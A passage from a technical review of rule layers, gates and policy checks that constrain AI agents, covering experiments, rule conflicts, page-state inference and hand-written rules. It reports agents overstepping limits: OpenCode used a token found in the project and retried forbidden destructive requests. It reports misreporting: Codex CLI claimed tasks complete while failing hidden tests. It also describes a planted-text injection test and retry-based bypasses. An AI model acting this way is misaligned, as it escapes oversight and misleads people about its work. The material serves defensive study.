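- A destructive administrator command offered a shortcut.
- Planted text told the agent to send its access token to a particular address.
- A file recommended an invented software package.

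In these tasks, the rules file contained an extra rule about the boundary. For the first three boundaries, Dhuri also built a gate, a program with no model in it that compared each request with a fixed list and refused the forbidden ones. The results for those three were:

| | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs with a forbidden request | 3 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
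| Runs in which one reached the service | 0 | 0 | 7 |

OpenCode made all five attempts behind the gate. In three of the seven runs without the gate, the service itself refused the request.

The table also shows the study's main flaw. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script left out the runs without it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rules file reduces violations when nothing enforces it. The gate's perfect record was guaranteed because it refused exactly the requests that the study counted as forbidden. The difference between three attempts and two means little.

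One result suggests that the written rule influenced an agent. In all five runs of the destructive-command task without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, which prohibited using credentials not provided for the task, no such token reached the service, though the gate stopped one attempt to use an administrator's token.

The rules file had a clearer effect on ordinary programming, where it lowered the average pass rate on the hidden tests from 98.2% to 90.9%. Almost all of the drop came from Codex CLI, whose rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

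Two lines in the file caused this. One required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. The other required an idempotency key, an identifier the caller sends so that a repeated request takes effect only once, wherever a request might be retried. Codex CLI wrote code that required the key where the tasks hadn't mentioned it, so the hidden tests, which never sent one, failed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported the task complete although it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

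This reading was defensible because the file also required agents to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous, but Dhuri had based the hidden tests on the opposite reading. The drop is therefore poor evidence that rules files make agents worse at programming. It better supports the view that a written rule is advice, since the same words led one agent to act differently from the other three. A gate applies its list the same way to every agent, although its author still has to choose the right reading.

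### Conflicts and deadlocks

The two lines that caused problems for Codex CLI are an example of conflicting rules. *VEPA* (2026), a system that revises its rules while an agent is in use, defines two rules as conflicting if they give opposite decisions on at least one event that both cover, called a witness. For example, one rule may allow any refund under 50, while another forbids refunds on clearance items. A refund of 30 for a clearance shirt is a witness, and it gives the rules' author a concrete case to decide.

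*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, requires rule authors to settle conflicts between rules in advance or have the harness escalate them. It doesn't let a model settle them during a run, because nobody could audit the decision. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives blocking rules priority over rules that only give guidance, but it lets a model select the most appropriate policy when a request matches several written in ordinary language.

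The simplest order of priority is to apply the most restrictive decision. Claude Code ranks "deny" first, then "defer", "ask" and "allow", and MAS-Guard ranks its interventions similarly. Under this order, a rule that allows an action can't create an exception to a rule that blocks it. If the clearance shirt is defective, the clearance rule still blocks the refund, even if another rule allows refunds on defective goods. The author has to add "unless the item is defective" to the clearance rule itself. *AgentGuard* (2026), which derives rules for coding agents from failed runs, gives every rule an "Unless" field for such exceptions.

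*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) compares numerical priorities first and compares the strictness of decisions only to break ties. This lets a high-priority exception override a denial, but a wrongly assigned priority can disable a safety rule. A lower-priority rule also never takes effect if a higher-priority rule covers all the same cases, a problem that *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) calls shadowing.

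Ranking decisions by strictness doesn't settle conflicts between substitutions. Claude Code runs hooks in parallel, so if two of them rewrite the same call, the rewrite that finishes last takes effect. Anthropic advises against having more than one hook rewrite the same call. AgentSpec's definition applies all violated rules but doesn't specify their order. If one rule ends the task and another runs a predefined action, the outcome may depend on which comes first.

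Rules can also deadlock an agent without conflicting. One rule might block a refund until the agent has created a return label, while another blocks the label until the agent has issued the refund, so the agent can do neither. A search for conflicts in VEPA's sense finds nothing, because the rules never give opposite decisions on the same event. Priorities don't help, because both decisions are blocks. An author can find such a loop by listing the actions that each rule requires first and checking whether any action depends on itself, directly or through other actions.

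A retry limit gets the agent out of a deadlock but doesn't repair the rules. Claude Code overrides a hook after it has prevented the agent from finishing eight times in a row without progress. ContextCov allows five rounds of correction, and 10% of the runs in Sharma's experiment reached that limit. The harness's response at the limit matters more than the number of retries. If it lets the action through, as ECLoop does after holding it back three times, an agent can get past the rule by retrying. That may be acceptable for a code edit that someone will review, but not for a payment, so the refund rule hands the decision to a person.

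The limit should also count every time the same rule blocks a proposal, even when the proposals differ. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests to the destructive route, using four different request methods and two different tokens. The gate refused them all.

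## How a rule layer infers page state and task type

The refund rule compared the task type and order number from the customer's message with the page type and order number on the screen. The harness has to infer each of these values, and a single mistake can make a well-written rule give the wrong verdict. For example, if the harness misreads order 1128 as 1182, the rule could let the agent refund the wrong customer.

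### Where page state comes from

A harness can read page state from the page's address, its element tree, its accessibility tree, a screenshot or the site's backend.

The simplest clue is the page's address. An address ending in `/orders/1182` may identify both the page type and the order. But the address often stays the same when a user picks a size, opens a dialog or applies a filter. *ACTIONENGINE* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched a shop's product list, left to read some reviews, and came back. The earlier filter was still applied, so the agent could not find the product it needed. A rule that checked only whether the product list was open would not have detected this.

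The element tree, or DOM, is the browser's structured record of the page's buttons, fields and text. It gives exact values, such as whether a box is ticked, but these can differ from what a person sees. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent built for a competition on live websites. Some of these sites hid digits by storing them in the tree as rare characters that only the site's own font displayed as digits. Charts may also be missing from the tree if a script draws them directly as pixels.

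Pages embedded in other pages (iframes) have their own element trees. Han's harness at first compared only the main page's tree before and after each action. It therefore reported that one successful click inside an iframe had no effect, and the agent abandoned the action.

The accessibility tree is a simpler version of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. It lists controls by role and name, but the names are useful only if the site labels its controls clearly. In one task studied by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code confused several filter controls because their labels were automatically generated IDs. A rule that triggers on a button named "Refund" would never run if the tree listed that button as "btn-4417". According to *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026), page data is incomplete and inconsistent because developers build sites mainly for people to look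 at.

A screenshot includes painted charts and custom fonts, but a model has to interpret it. The screenshot also omits anything further down the page and any value that appears only when the pointer hovers over a chart. Browsers draw some dropdown menus outside the page, so these menus never appeared when open in the screenshots from Han's harness. In one task, the agent clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up.

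Screenshots also caused a scaling error. The model's interface shrank each image before the model received it, but the harness treated the model's coordinates as positions on the full-size image, so every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges. A rule that looks up which button the agent is about to click also needs the corrected coordinates.

The backend holds what the site has recorded, which may differ from what the agent believes it has done. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) includes a button whose requests never take effect. The failed runs include seven consecutive clicks on this button, and a message that an order had been placed when the required cart item did not exist. A backend query would expose both problems. But a harness often has no access to the backend of someone else's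 site, and the backend usually doesn't record choices the user has made but not yet submitted. A rule for "Add to cart" therefore has to read the page, while a rule against paying a refund twice should check the backend if it is accessible.

### Learning page types in advance

A rule that requires an order page needs some way to recognise one. ActionEngine, the system built by Zhong and colleagues, learns a site's page types before it receives any tasks. It stores them in a state machine

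M = (S, O, T),

where S is the set of page types, O is the set of operations available on them, and T gives the page type that each operation leads to. A page type is defined by its combination of interface parts. For example, every forum page on a discussion site has a navigation bar, a filter and a list of posts, so two forums with different posts have the same type.

A model-driven crawler builds the state machine in four steps:

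1. It explores the site, following all the navigation links but only a sample of the links to individual items.
2. It defines the operations on each page type, such as opening a post or reading the list, and records how to find the elements they use.
3. It tries the operations on the live site and notes details that the page does not show, such as whether a search needs an exact match.
4. It tests every operation and repairs those that fail.

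On four sites from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, the crawl took from 36 minutes to over four hours per site and found 57 to 219 page types. When a task arrives, a model writes a program from the stored operations. Each operation lists its starting page type as a precondition. If the program would run an operation from the wrong page type, ordinary code finds a path through the state machine and inserts the missing steps, much as STRIPS created a subproblem.

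The live site may still differ from the stored version. When an operation fails, a component called the Patcher inspects the current page, repairs the step and continues. If the state machine was wrong, the Patcher also corrects it for later tasks. Zhong and colleagues ran the Patcher on one practice task for each WebArena task template, then switched it off and tested the system on 655 tasks. The repairs raised the success rate from 73.1% to 91.2%. Because the practice tasks came from the same templates as the test tasks, the gain might be smaller on other kinds of tasks.

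On the shop administration site, which the researchers treat as representative, the repairs corrected how the system located elements, improved descriptions, and added waits where a page took time to update. Without the waits, a harness can read a table before a new filter has taken effect. The repairs added no new page types.

Page types leave out details that many rules need. Orders 1128 and 1182 have the same page type, so the refund rule must still read the order number from the live page. A test site and a live site built from the same templates would also share page types, though deleting a record does real harm only on the live one. Even on the right page, an agent can make mistakes. In *WebNavigator* (2026), which also uses a stored graph of each site, such mistakes caused 58.7% of failures on WebArena, while choosing no page or the wrong one caused 12.4%.

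### A limit of ten scrolls

Some rules depend on how a page changes over several steps. The competition code that Han started from ended a task after ten consecutive scrolls, presumably to stop stuck agents, but it also stopped an agent that was reading a long table. Han changed the rule to end the task only if the page had also stopped changing, and two of the three tasks in a small test then succeeded. Han wrote the new rule by hand but derived it from an observed failure of the old one.

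The number of scrolls was only a rough sign that the agent was stuck. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) defines unproductive scrolling as repeated movement up and down "without extracting new evidence or changing strategy". Checking whether the page is changing comes closer to this definition but can still mislead. Han's harness compares the page's address, title, number of elements, length of text, scroll position and keyboard focus before and after each action. If the scroll rule uses the same comparison, an agent that keeps moving up and down past the same rows will appear to be changing the page, because its scroll position changes.

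A lack of change doesn't prove that an agent is stuck. Han tried ending tasks after six steps without a change. The rule stopped one run that would have succeeded and rescued none, so Han removed it.

The result of a rule that reads the trace also depends on how the harness records events. In an example from Barke and Murali, an agent reserves a resource and then delegates work on it to a second agent. The harness could record the first agent as releasing the resource either before the second agent starts or after it finishes. A rule against reserving a resource twice without releasing it in between may pass in the first case and fail in the second, though the agents did the same thing.

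### Assigning a task type

The simplest way to assign a task type is to look for phrases in the user's request. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) does this to decide whether a rule applies. Phrase matching is fast and repeatable, but people can ask for the same thing in many ways. A rule that looks for "refund" would miss a customer who asked for "the money back" and would wrongly apply to one who wrote "I don't want a refund, just a larger size".

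A rule layer can use a model to recognise the task type even when users word their requests differently. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) presents AgentWarden, which uses a small model to classify the user's first message as one of six task types: summarisation, file reading, web research, code execution, email or unknown. The type determines which tools the agent may use. For example, a summarisation task gets tools for reading and searching but none for editing files.

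When the model's confidence is below 0.7, which happens in about 12% of sessions, AgentWarden assigns the type "unknown" and allows only read-only tools. This prevents unwanted changes, but it also blocks edits that users need. The restriction doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong. If the harness classifies a session only by its first message, a user who asks for a summary of a report and then asks for its spelling to be corrected will have an agent with no tool for making the corrections.

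The type can also determine which rules the harness loads in the first place. *AgentGuard* uses this kind of routing, choosing a category from the instruction and loading only the rules for that category. In the shoe shop, a wrong type could have these effects:

| Customer's request | Assigned type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money back for torn shoes | Exchange | The refund rule blocks a valid refund |
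| A larger size | Refund | The refund rule allows a refund that nobody asked for |
| A refund, and a new delivery address | Refund only | The harness never loads the identity check for address changes |

The first error is a false block and the other two are misses. The third is especially hard to notice because the assigned type is partly correct and the missing rule leaves no record of a decision.

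Attaching important rules to actions instead of task types avoids this problem. The shop could require an identity check before any address change, whatever the customer first asked for. AgentWarden, for example, blocks its most dangerous tools, such as the one that runs shell commands, for every task type.

### VeriSafe Agent

A task type such as "refund" leaves out most of the user's request, including the order number. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriSafe Agent, a system for agents that operate phone apps, which turns the whole request into conditions that code can check. The paper's main example is a request to book a table at restaurant R for a time before 7 PM, and to do nothing if no table is free.

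The app's developers first list the facts that matter. For a reservation app, `RestaurantInfo` holds the restaurant's name, and `ReserveInfo` holds the date, the time and whether a table is available. The developers also attach code to the relevant buttons. When the agent tries to press one, this code reports how the facts would change and holds back the button's normal effect until the check is complete.

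A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, then translates the request into rules that use these facts:

1. RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available = true) → Reserve
2. Reserve ∧ ReserveResult(success = true) → Done
3. RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available ≠ true) → Done

Each rule is a Horn clause, a list of conditions joined by "and" that leads to a single conclusion. The first rule gives the conditions for making the reservation, and the other two for finishing the task. Every fact starts undefined, and any comparison with an undefined fact is false. The agent therefore can't use the third rule to finish before the app has shown whether a table is available.

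VeriSafe Agent checks the translation before using it. Code checks for errors in form, such as a number where the restaurant's name should be. One model then translates the rules back into ordinary language, and another compares the result with the original request. If either check finds a problem, the model that wrote the rules tries again.

VeriSafe Agent checks the expected facts each time an action would change them. A false condition usually produces only a warning, because a correct sequence of steps can pass through states that look wrong. For example, an agent that needs three apples may at first have only one in the cart. The agent can override a warning by repeating the action. But if the agent has marked the action as critical, meaning that it directly achieves a goal such as `Reserve`, VeriSafe Agent blocks it until every condition holds and reports the unmet conditions to the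 agent.

Lee and colleagues tested these checks on 300 instructions across 18 apps. Half came with a sequence of actions that carried them out correctly. For the other half, the researchers changed a detail in the instruction, such as "top-selling books" to "newly released books", and kept the old actions. The best version of VeriSafe Agent judged 98.3% of cases correctly. Its reported error rates correspond to four false alarms and one miss. This version already had a list of the conditions likely to matter for each instruction, and accuracy was 94.3% without it.

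The researchers did not have the apps' source code, so they labelled the facts on each screen by hand. The test therefore measures how well the system translates requests and checks actions when its page state is correct. Errors in reading the page would lower the accuracy.

VeriSafe Agent also helped an agent complete harder tasks, which averaged 19 steps. The agent finished 10 of 25 on its own. With VeriSafe Agent's feedback, it completed 9 of the 15 it had failed, or 13 with the list of likely conditions. With feedback from a model that reviewed each action, it completed none of those 15. Blocking may account for only part of the gain, because VeriSafe Agent also gives the agent a running list of what it still has to do.

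The strict check relies on the agent to recognise critical actions. If the agent doesn't realise that a button completes a reservation, it receives only a warning and can press the button again. Text comparison could also cause misses, because VeriSafe Agent treats two pieces of text as equal if a model scores their similarity at 0.7 or higher. This lets "Jan 01" match "January 1st", but it might also let one branch of a restaurant match another.

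### Page conditions that change what a click does

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a laptop, and the shop automatically adds a warranty to the cart. Clicking "Checkout" is the right next step, but it would also buy the warranty. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) studies cases like this, where the result of a suitable click depends on a preselected option or an earlier setting. Under this report's definitions, the click is invalid because one of its preconditions is that the cart contains only what the user asked for. A rule can catch it only if the rule's author thought to check the cart.

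Blocking the click prevents the unwanted purchase but leaves the warranty in the cart. The researchers' system, Veer, removes the warranty before the click, an approach they call prospective state intervention. Veer determines what the user authorised from the original request alone, so nothing on the website can extend that permission. Before each action, it predicts the result from the current page and relevant earlier steps. If the result would include something unauthorised, Veer identifies what has to change and what has to stay the same, such as the laptop in the cart. It plans all the corrective steps before taking any, because trying them out would alter the live site. After each step, it checks that the page changed as expected and replans if it didn't.

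Yang and colleagues tested Veer on two benchmarks of websites with deceptive designs. TrickyArena's tasks have either one deceptive feature or several, and WebDecept consists of shopping tasks.

| | TrickyArena, one feature | TrickyArena, several | WebDecept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcome without Veer | 29.5% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| Unwanted outcome with Veer | 4.5% | 14.7% | 0.3% |
| Task completed without Veer | 80.7% | 66.2% | 47.6% |
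| Task completed with Veer | 86.4% | 72.1% | 41.0% |

Veer completed fewer WebDecept tasks than the unprotected agent, partly because two of the seven deceptive scenarios have no specified way to finish safely. Without those two scenarios, Veer raised completion from 50.2% to 57.3% and had no unwanted outcomes. Veer can only use what the website reveals, so it could not remove a charge the site never displays.

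### The delay between check and action

A rule can read the page correctly and still allow an invalid action if the page changes before the action runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, divide the relevant page changes into three kinds:

- The layout changes, as when a subscription pop-up appears over the link that the agent is about to click.
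- The data changes, as when a ticket price rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a limit of $600 has decided to buy.
- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

The researchers tested ten browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Seven failed in all 14 cases. The other three withstood the layout changes because they selected page elements directly instead of clicking at screen coordinates. Selecting elements directly didn't help with other kinds of change, such as a price increase, because the "Buy" button is still the same element afterward.

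Most of the delay comes while the model decides what to do, which can take ten seconds or more. Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that records changes to the page's elements and layout during this time. Just before the action runs, the harness checks the record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested the monitor on one of the agents that had failed every case, and it had no failures in ten runs of each case. A written warning to the agent about page changes made no measurable difference.

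The test counted errors caused by page changes but did not measure how many tasks the agent completed. Every case involved a page change, so even a harness that cancelled every action would have scored perfectly. On ordinary websites, the monitor can react to harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, and stop a valid action. A rule that rechecks only the ticket price just before the purchase would cause fewer false blocks but miss other changes.

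Any rule layer can shorten the delay between reading the page and acting on it by reading the page after the model proposes an action, instead of reusing the observation it gave the model. If a person has to approve the action, the harness should check again after the approval. Barke and Murali make a similar point about facts from earlier steps. If an agent checks someone's calendar at the start of a long conversation, it should check the calendar again before booking a meeting.

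Even with a fresh check, a short gap remains before the click. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the harness sent the check and the click to the browser as separate commands, which left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. They propose a single browser operation that takes the click together with its precondition, such as the identity and position of the button and the text that the rule relies on. The browser would click only if the precondition still held, and would otherwise return an error so that the agent could look at the page again. Browsers do not yet offer agents such an operation, and it would check only what is on the page. If the ticket price has changed on the seller's server but not yet on the screen, the server has to check the price, for example by accepting a maximum price along with the order.

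## Rules written by hand

Once a harness can read the page and the user's request, someone has to decide which conditions each action must meet. People who write these conditions by hand usually work from the agent's tool interface, a policy document or a workflow description.

### From a tool interface

A tool interface lists the actions an agent can take and what each one operates on. In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) used such a list to write a checker for a household robot in AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator of furnished rooms. A language model plans the robot's work as a series of steps, each with a verb and an object, such as "Pick potato". For each verb, the researchers wrote down what must be true before the action and what the action changes, as in STRIPS. The checker is about 250 lines of Python and calls no model.

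It keeps track of five facts: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which devices are on. The most common rules are:

| Verb | Precondition |
|---|---|
| Pick | The robot has found an object and its hand is empty |
| Place | The robot is holding something and has arrived at the place named in the step |
| Open, Close, TurnOn, TurnOff | The object named in the step is the one the robot has found |
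| PutIn | The container is open |

The checker works through the plan before the robot moves. If a step's preconditions hold, the checker updates the five facts with the step's effects and moves to the next step. At the first step whose preconditions don't hold, it stops and returns the step's position, the action and a reason from a fixed list. For example, if the plan has the robot pick up a potato before finding one, the reason is that a "Find" step is missing. The model then rewrites only that part of the plan. Because the checker predicts the facts instead of reading them from the room, it can approve a step that later fails, for instance if the potato is not in the expected place.

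In a test with four models and 38 tasks, the checker blocked 206 actions. It helped most with a planner that writes the whole plan at once and has no checks of its own, raising the share of steps that the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points. Three other planners, which were more structured, gained between 1.6 and 8.1 points, and none of those gains was statistically significant.

The simulator accepts or rejects steps independently of the checker, so it provides a separate test of the checker's work. But a robot can carry out every step of a plan and still not do what the user wanted. On VirtualHome, a household benchmark with separate scoring, the checker raised the executability of two small models' plans by about 3.6 points but did not make the plans more correct.

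### From a policy document

An interface shows what an action needs in order to work. It seldom contains the rules of the business that owns the tool, so for those an author turns to the written policy. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, turned parts of τ²-Bench's airline policy into four gates. Each gate is a short function that reads the proposed call and the airline's database, then allows or rejects the call. The gates enforce these rules:

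- The agent may cancel a booking only if the fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown make it eligible.
- A baggage change must apply the free allowance correctly and must not remove bags against the policy.
- The number of passengers on a booking must stay the same.
- The agent must read a record during the current session before changing it.

GPT-4o mini attempted 50 tasks five times each. With the gates, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with 15 new runs per task produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in an experiment that the researchers did not repeat.

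Almost all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 blocks were all correct. For another of the four gates, only 5% of blocks were correct. That gate also encoded a rule from the policy, so a rule based on an official text can still work badly, and an author has to test each one separately. Gates added little in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own preconditions.

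### From a workflow

Some rules concern the order of steps. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a design that the company calls tool sequence guardrails. In its example, an agent that transfers money has to take four steps in order:

1. Verify the customer's identity.
2. Validate the account.
3. Approve the transaction.
4. Execute the transfer.

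A request to execute a transfer can look valid on its own even if the agent has skipped a required approval, so the guardrail compares each request with the current state of the workflow and the steps already completed. It checks that the prerequisites are complete, that the step belongs at this point, and that the agent has not exceeded a limit on retries or repeated use. If a check fails, the guardrail blocks the request and returns a structured message that names the missing step. The agent can then complete that step, change its plan or escalate the case.

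Teams can write the prerequisites and limits in a configuration file, so they don't have to change program code whenever the workflow changes. They must still define each prerequisite carefully. For example, if an agent prepares two transfers, approval of one should not unlock the other. American Express presents the design as a general pattern and reports no measurements.

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested a rule of this kind on customer-service tasks for a bank. The rule required the agent to verify the customer's identity before any action that changes data. One version enforced the rule with a state machine that tracked the phase of the conversation and offered the agent only the tools for that phase. The other checked every call that changes data, without tracking phases.

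| Enforcement | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Check on each call | 0% | 49.0% |

The state machine had to infer the phase, and a wrong inference could let an unverified change through. It also withheld tools, which helps explain why the agent completed so few tasks. The check on each call depended only on whether verification had succeeded. With this check, none of the 467 changes came before verification. The design guaranteed that result, but not that the agent would complete as many tasks as before.

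This comparison used DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which rarely broke the rule even without enforcement. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a change before verification in 41.7% of tasks when the rule was not enforced. The check would block Haiku far more often and could affect task completion differently.

### How many requirements code can enforce

These examples show that some requirements translate well into code. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how common such requirements are. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks that test agents' security or safety.

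Of the 80 benchmarks, 49 (61%) gave the agent no security or safety requirements. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent is expected to refuse to forge a passport but is never instructed to put safety above the user's request. Another 19 (24%) gave only general goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". Together, these 68 benchmarks (85%) had no verifiable requirements. Only seven benchmarks had verifiable requirements, two of them written for individual tasks. The researchers could not classify the remaining five.

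An author can't turn a requirement into a rule if nobody has stated it. The researchers considered recovering the missing requirements from the benchmarks' test data, but the data contained contradictions. In CRMArena-Pro, which tests agents on sales and customer records, one task expects the agent to refuse to judge whether a sales lead is qualified, while another expects an answer to almost the same question.

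All five benchmarks in the review that have verifiable rules for the whole agent test agents with a narrow job, such as handling airline bookings. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules. A narrow job has a limited set of tools and tasks, so an author can list what should never happen. But the review covers research benchmarks, and companies may write more precise policies for their own agents.

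The researchers then examined individual requirements from the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, the in-car voice assistant benchmark CAR-bench, and the policy that models had drafted for MedAgentBench. They excluded requirements that the agent's behaviour could not fulfil and sentences that only gave information. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 requirements (74%).

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable in code |
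|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements (95%). Most often, the code validates a call against the data, for example by confirming that a ticket belongs to the user. Other checks reject output in the wrong format, ask the user for confirmation rather than leaving that to the model, or display a fixed message after an action. The other five requirements, all from MedAgentBench, need code that tracks the order of calls or how information moves between tools.

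The 74% applies to policies that were already fairly precise. The researchers chose τ²-Bench and CAR-bench because those benchmarks had verifiable requirements, and they had a model draft most of the MedAgentBench policy, asking it for verifiable rules. The share would probably be lower for an ordinary company handbook.

### The requirements that code could not enforce

The remaining 33 requirements, or 26%, mostly concern what the agent says or how it interprets the user. Hong and colleagues found four recurring themes:

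- **Style.** A medical assistant must stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgements.
- **Invented information.** An airline agent must not provide information that came from neither the user nor the tools.
- **Procedure.** An airline agent must ask for the user's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense.** An airline agent must not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it.

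The procedure requirement resembles the American Express workflow, but asking a customer a question is not a tool call, so a layer that checks only tool calls has no step to block. A developer could still enforce the order by splitting the job between two agents, one for each stage, but that requires changing the whole system instead of adding one check.

The compensation requirement is hard to enforce in code because people can ask for money in many ways. The researchers suggest a cruder version that blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This would prevent unrequested payments, but it would also block a customer who wrote "I want my money back for the delay". Developers can accept such false blocks, or have a model judge whether the requirement is met and accept its occasional errors.

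### Violations and completed tasks

In the last part of the study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the coded checks. The prompts included the full policy in both conditions.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
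| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The researchers also had a model write 50 medical tasks in which the user tries to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule. Without the checks, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of these tasks.

With the checks in place, the violation rate was zero by design in every test. CAR-bench's own score for following the policy, which relies partly on a model's judgement, is more independent evidence. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

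The violation rates without checks may be somewhat too high. Some checks needed an extra argument, such as the user's ID, so the researchers paused the run and asked the agent for it. If the agent could not supply it, they counted the run as a violation.

On every benchmark, the agents completed more tasks with the checks than without them, but only the gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. τ²-Bench has just 50 airline tasks, so even GPT-4o's gain of 12 points could be due to chance.

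The MedAgentBench gain also depends on the baseline. In the original benchmark, the agent writes its own web requests to the medical-record system. Hong and colleagues replaced these requests with eight specific tools, which lowered the violation rate from 39% to 23% but lowered the completion rate from 64% to 59%. Adding the checks raised the completion rate to 67%, which is not significantly better than the original 64%. The results give no sign that these checks reduce task completion, and the evidence that they increase it is weaker.

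### Why write rules by hand

A hand-written rule can be traced to the requirement behind it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a systematic method that splits a policy into numbered requirements and links each one to its rule. With these links, the rules' author can find requirements that are not enforced, rules that have no stated justification, and rules that depend on a clause that has changed. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the policy version with every decision, so that a reviewer can later establish why the harness blocked an action.

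People can also read the rules. Anyone who knows the robot can understand "Pick requires an empty hand" and object if it is wrong. But some errors are hard to spot by reading. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn written policies into rules. From the clause "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the user. The rule also blocked the two lookups that perform the authentication, so the agent could never start. A person could easily write the same rule, because it matches the clause word for word. Finding the mistake requires comparing the rule with the list of tools.

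The strongest reason to write rules from a specification is that they can prevent a failure that has never happened. An engineer can read in the specification that passengers may not be added to a booking, and write a check that blocks this before the agent handles its first customer. This matters most when a single failure can do serious damage, because a team that waits for evidence before protecting a production database may lose the database first.

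### The labour of writing rules

Yu and colleagues object that a person has to write and maintain every rule, so the bottleneck moves from the model to the engineer. The work also starts again in each new setting. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or restrict an action. Software could in principle observe compliance with 83% of them, but only about a quarter of those contained every command and file path that a rule would need. To enforce "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, the person writing the rule first has to find out which command runs the tests in that project.

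Zheng and colleagues estimate, based on typical pay, that a hand-written rule costs roughly $11 of a US software engineer's time. GPT-5.5 wrote rules for 607 of the statements at $0.028 each. At those prices, all 607 would cost about $6,700 by hand and $17 with the model. The model's cost excludes the time people spent reviewing a sample of its rules.

A few simple rules can provide most of the benefit. SAGE's checker is short, and a single cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain for GPT-4o mini. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, most of the policies that organisations need are just checks on whether a certain step has occurred or a limit has been exceeded. An author can write many of these by filling in a template.

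A check can be simple to code and still require expert knowledge. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the enforceable MedAgentBench requirements because they had no medical expert to supply details such as the right dosage units for each drug, which a template would not have provided.

A model can also draft the rules, with people or programs checking them. On τ²-Bench, rules that Yu and colleagues produced with a small open model did not perform significantly worse than a set of 16 hand-written rules. The only significant difference, in the success rate on a single attempt, favoured the model's rules, but the test was too small to establish that the two sets are equally good. An automatic check repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop, because they could not work as written. Some relied on arguments that the tool does not accept. One required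 confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed the customer's approval to look up a flight.

### Failures the author did not foresee

People can write rules only for problems they think of. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that would be easy to overlook. A user adds a medical appointment to a calendar, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, but the email also reveals what the appointment is for. Reading the calendar, moving a meeting and sending an email are all part of the agent's job, and the harm comes from the combination.

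The researchers propose finding such failures with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. For the calendar agent, it works as follows:

1. List the people whom the agent affects, including colleagues who never use it.
2. Write down what each of them values, such as the user's privacy.
3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak of private information.
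4. Identify behaviour that could cause the loss, such as putting private details in an email.
5. Decide which losses are serious enough to address, and write a requirement for each.
6. Turn the requirement into a rule that code can enforce, such as blocking an email that contains information private to someone other than the recipient.

The final rule works only if the harness can identify which information is private. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools label their outputs, for example by marking an event's title as private. They tested the design in a formal model. A program searched all sequences of steps up to a fixed length and found no leak with the rules in place. They had not yet built the design into a working agent.

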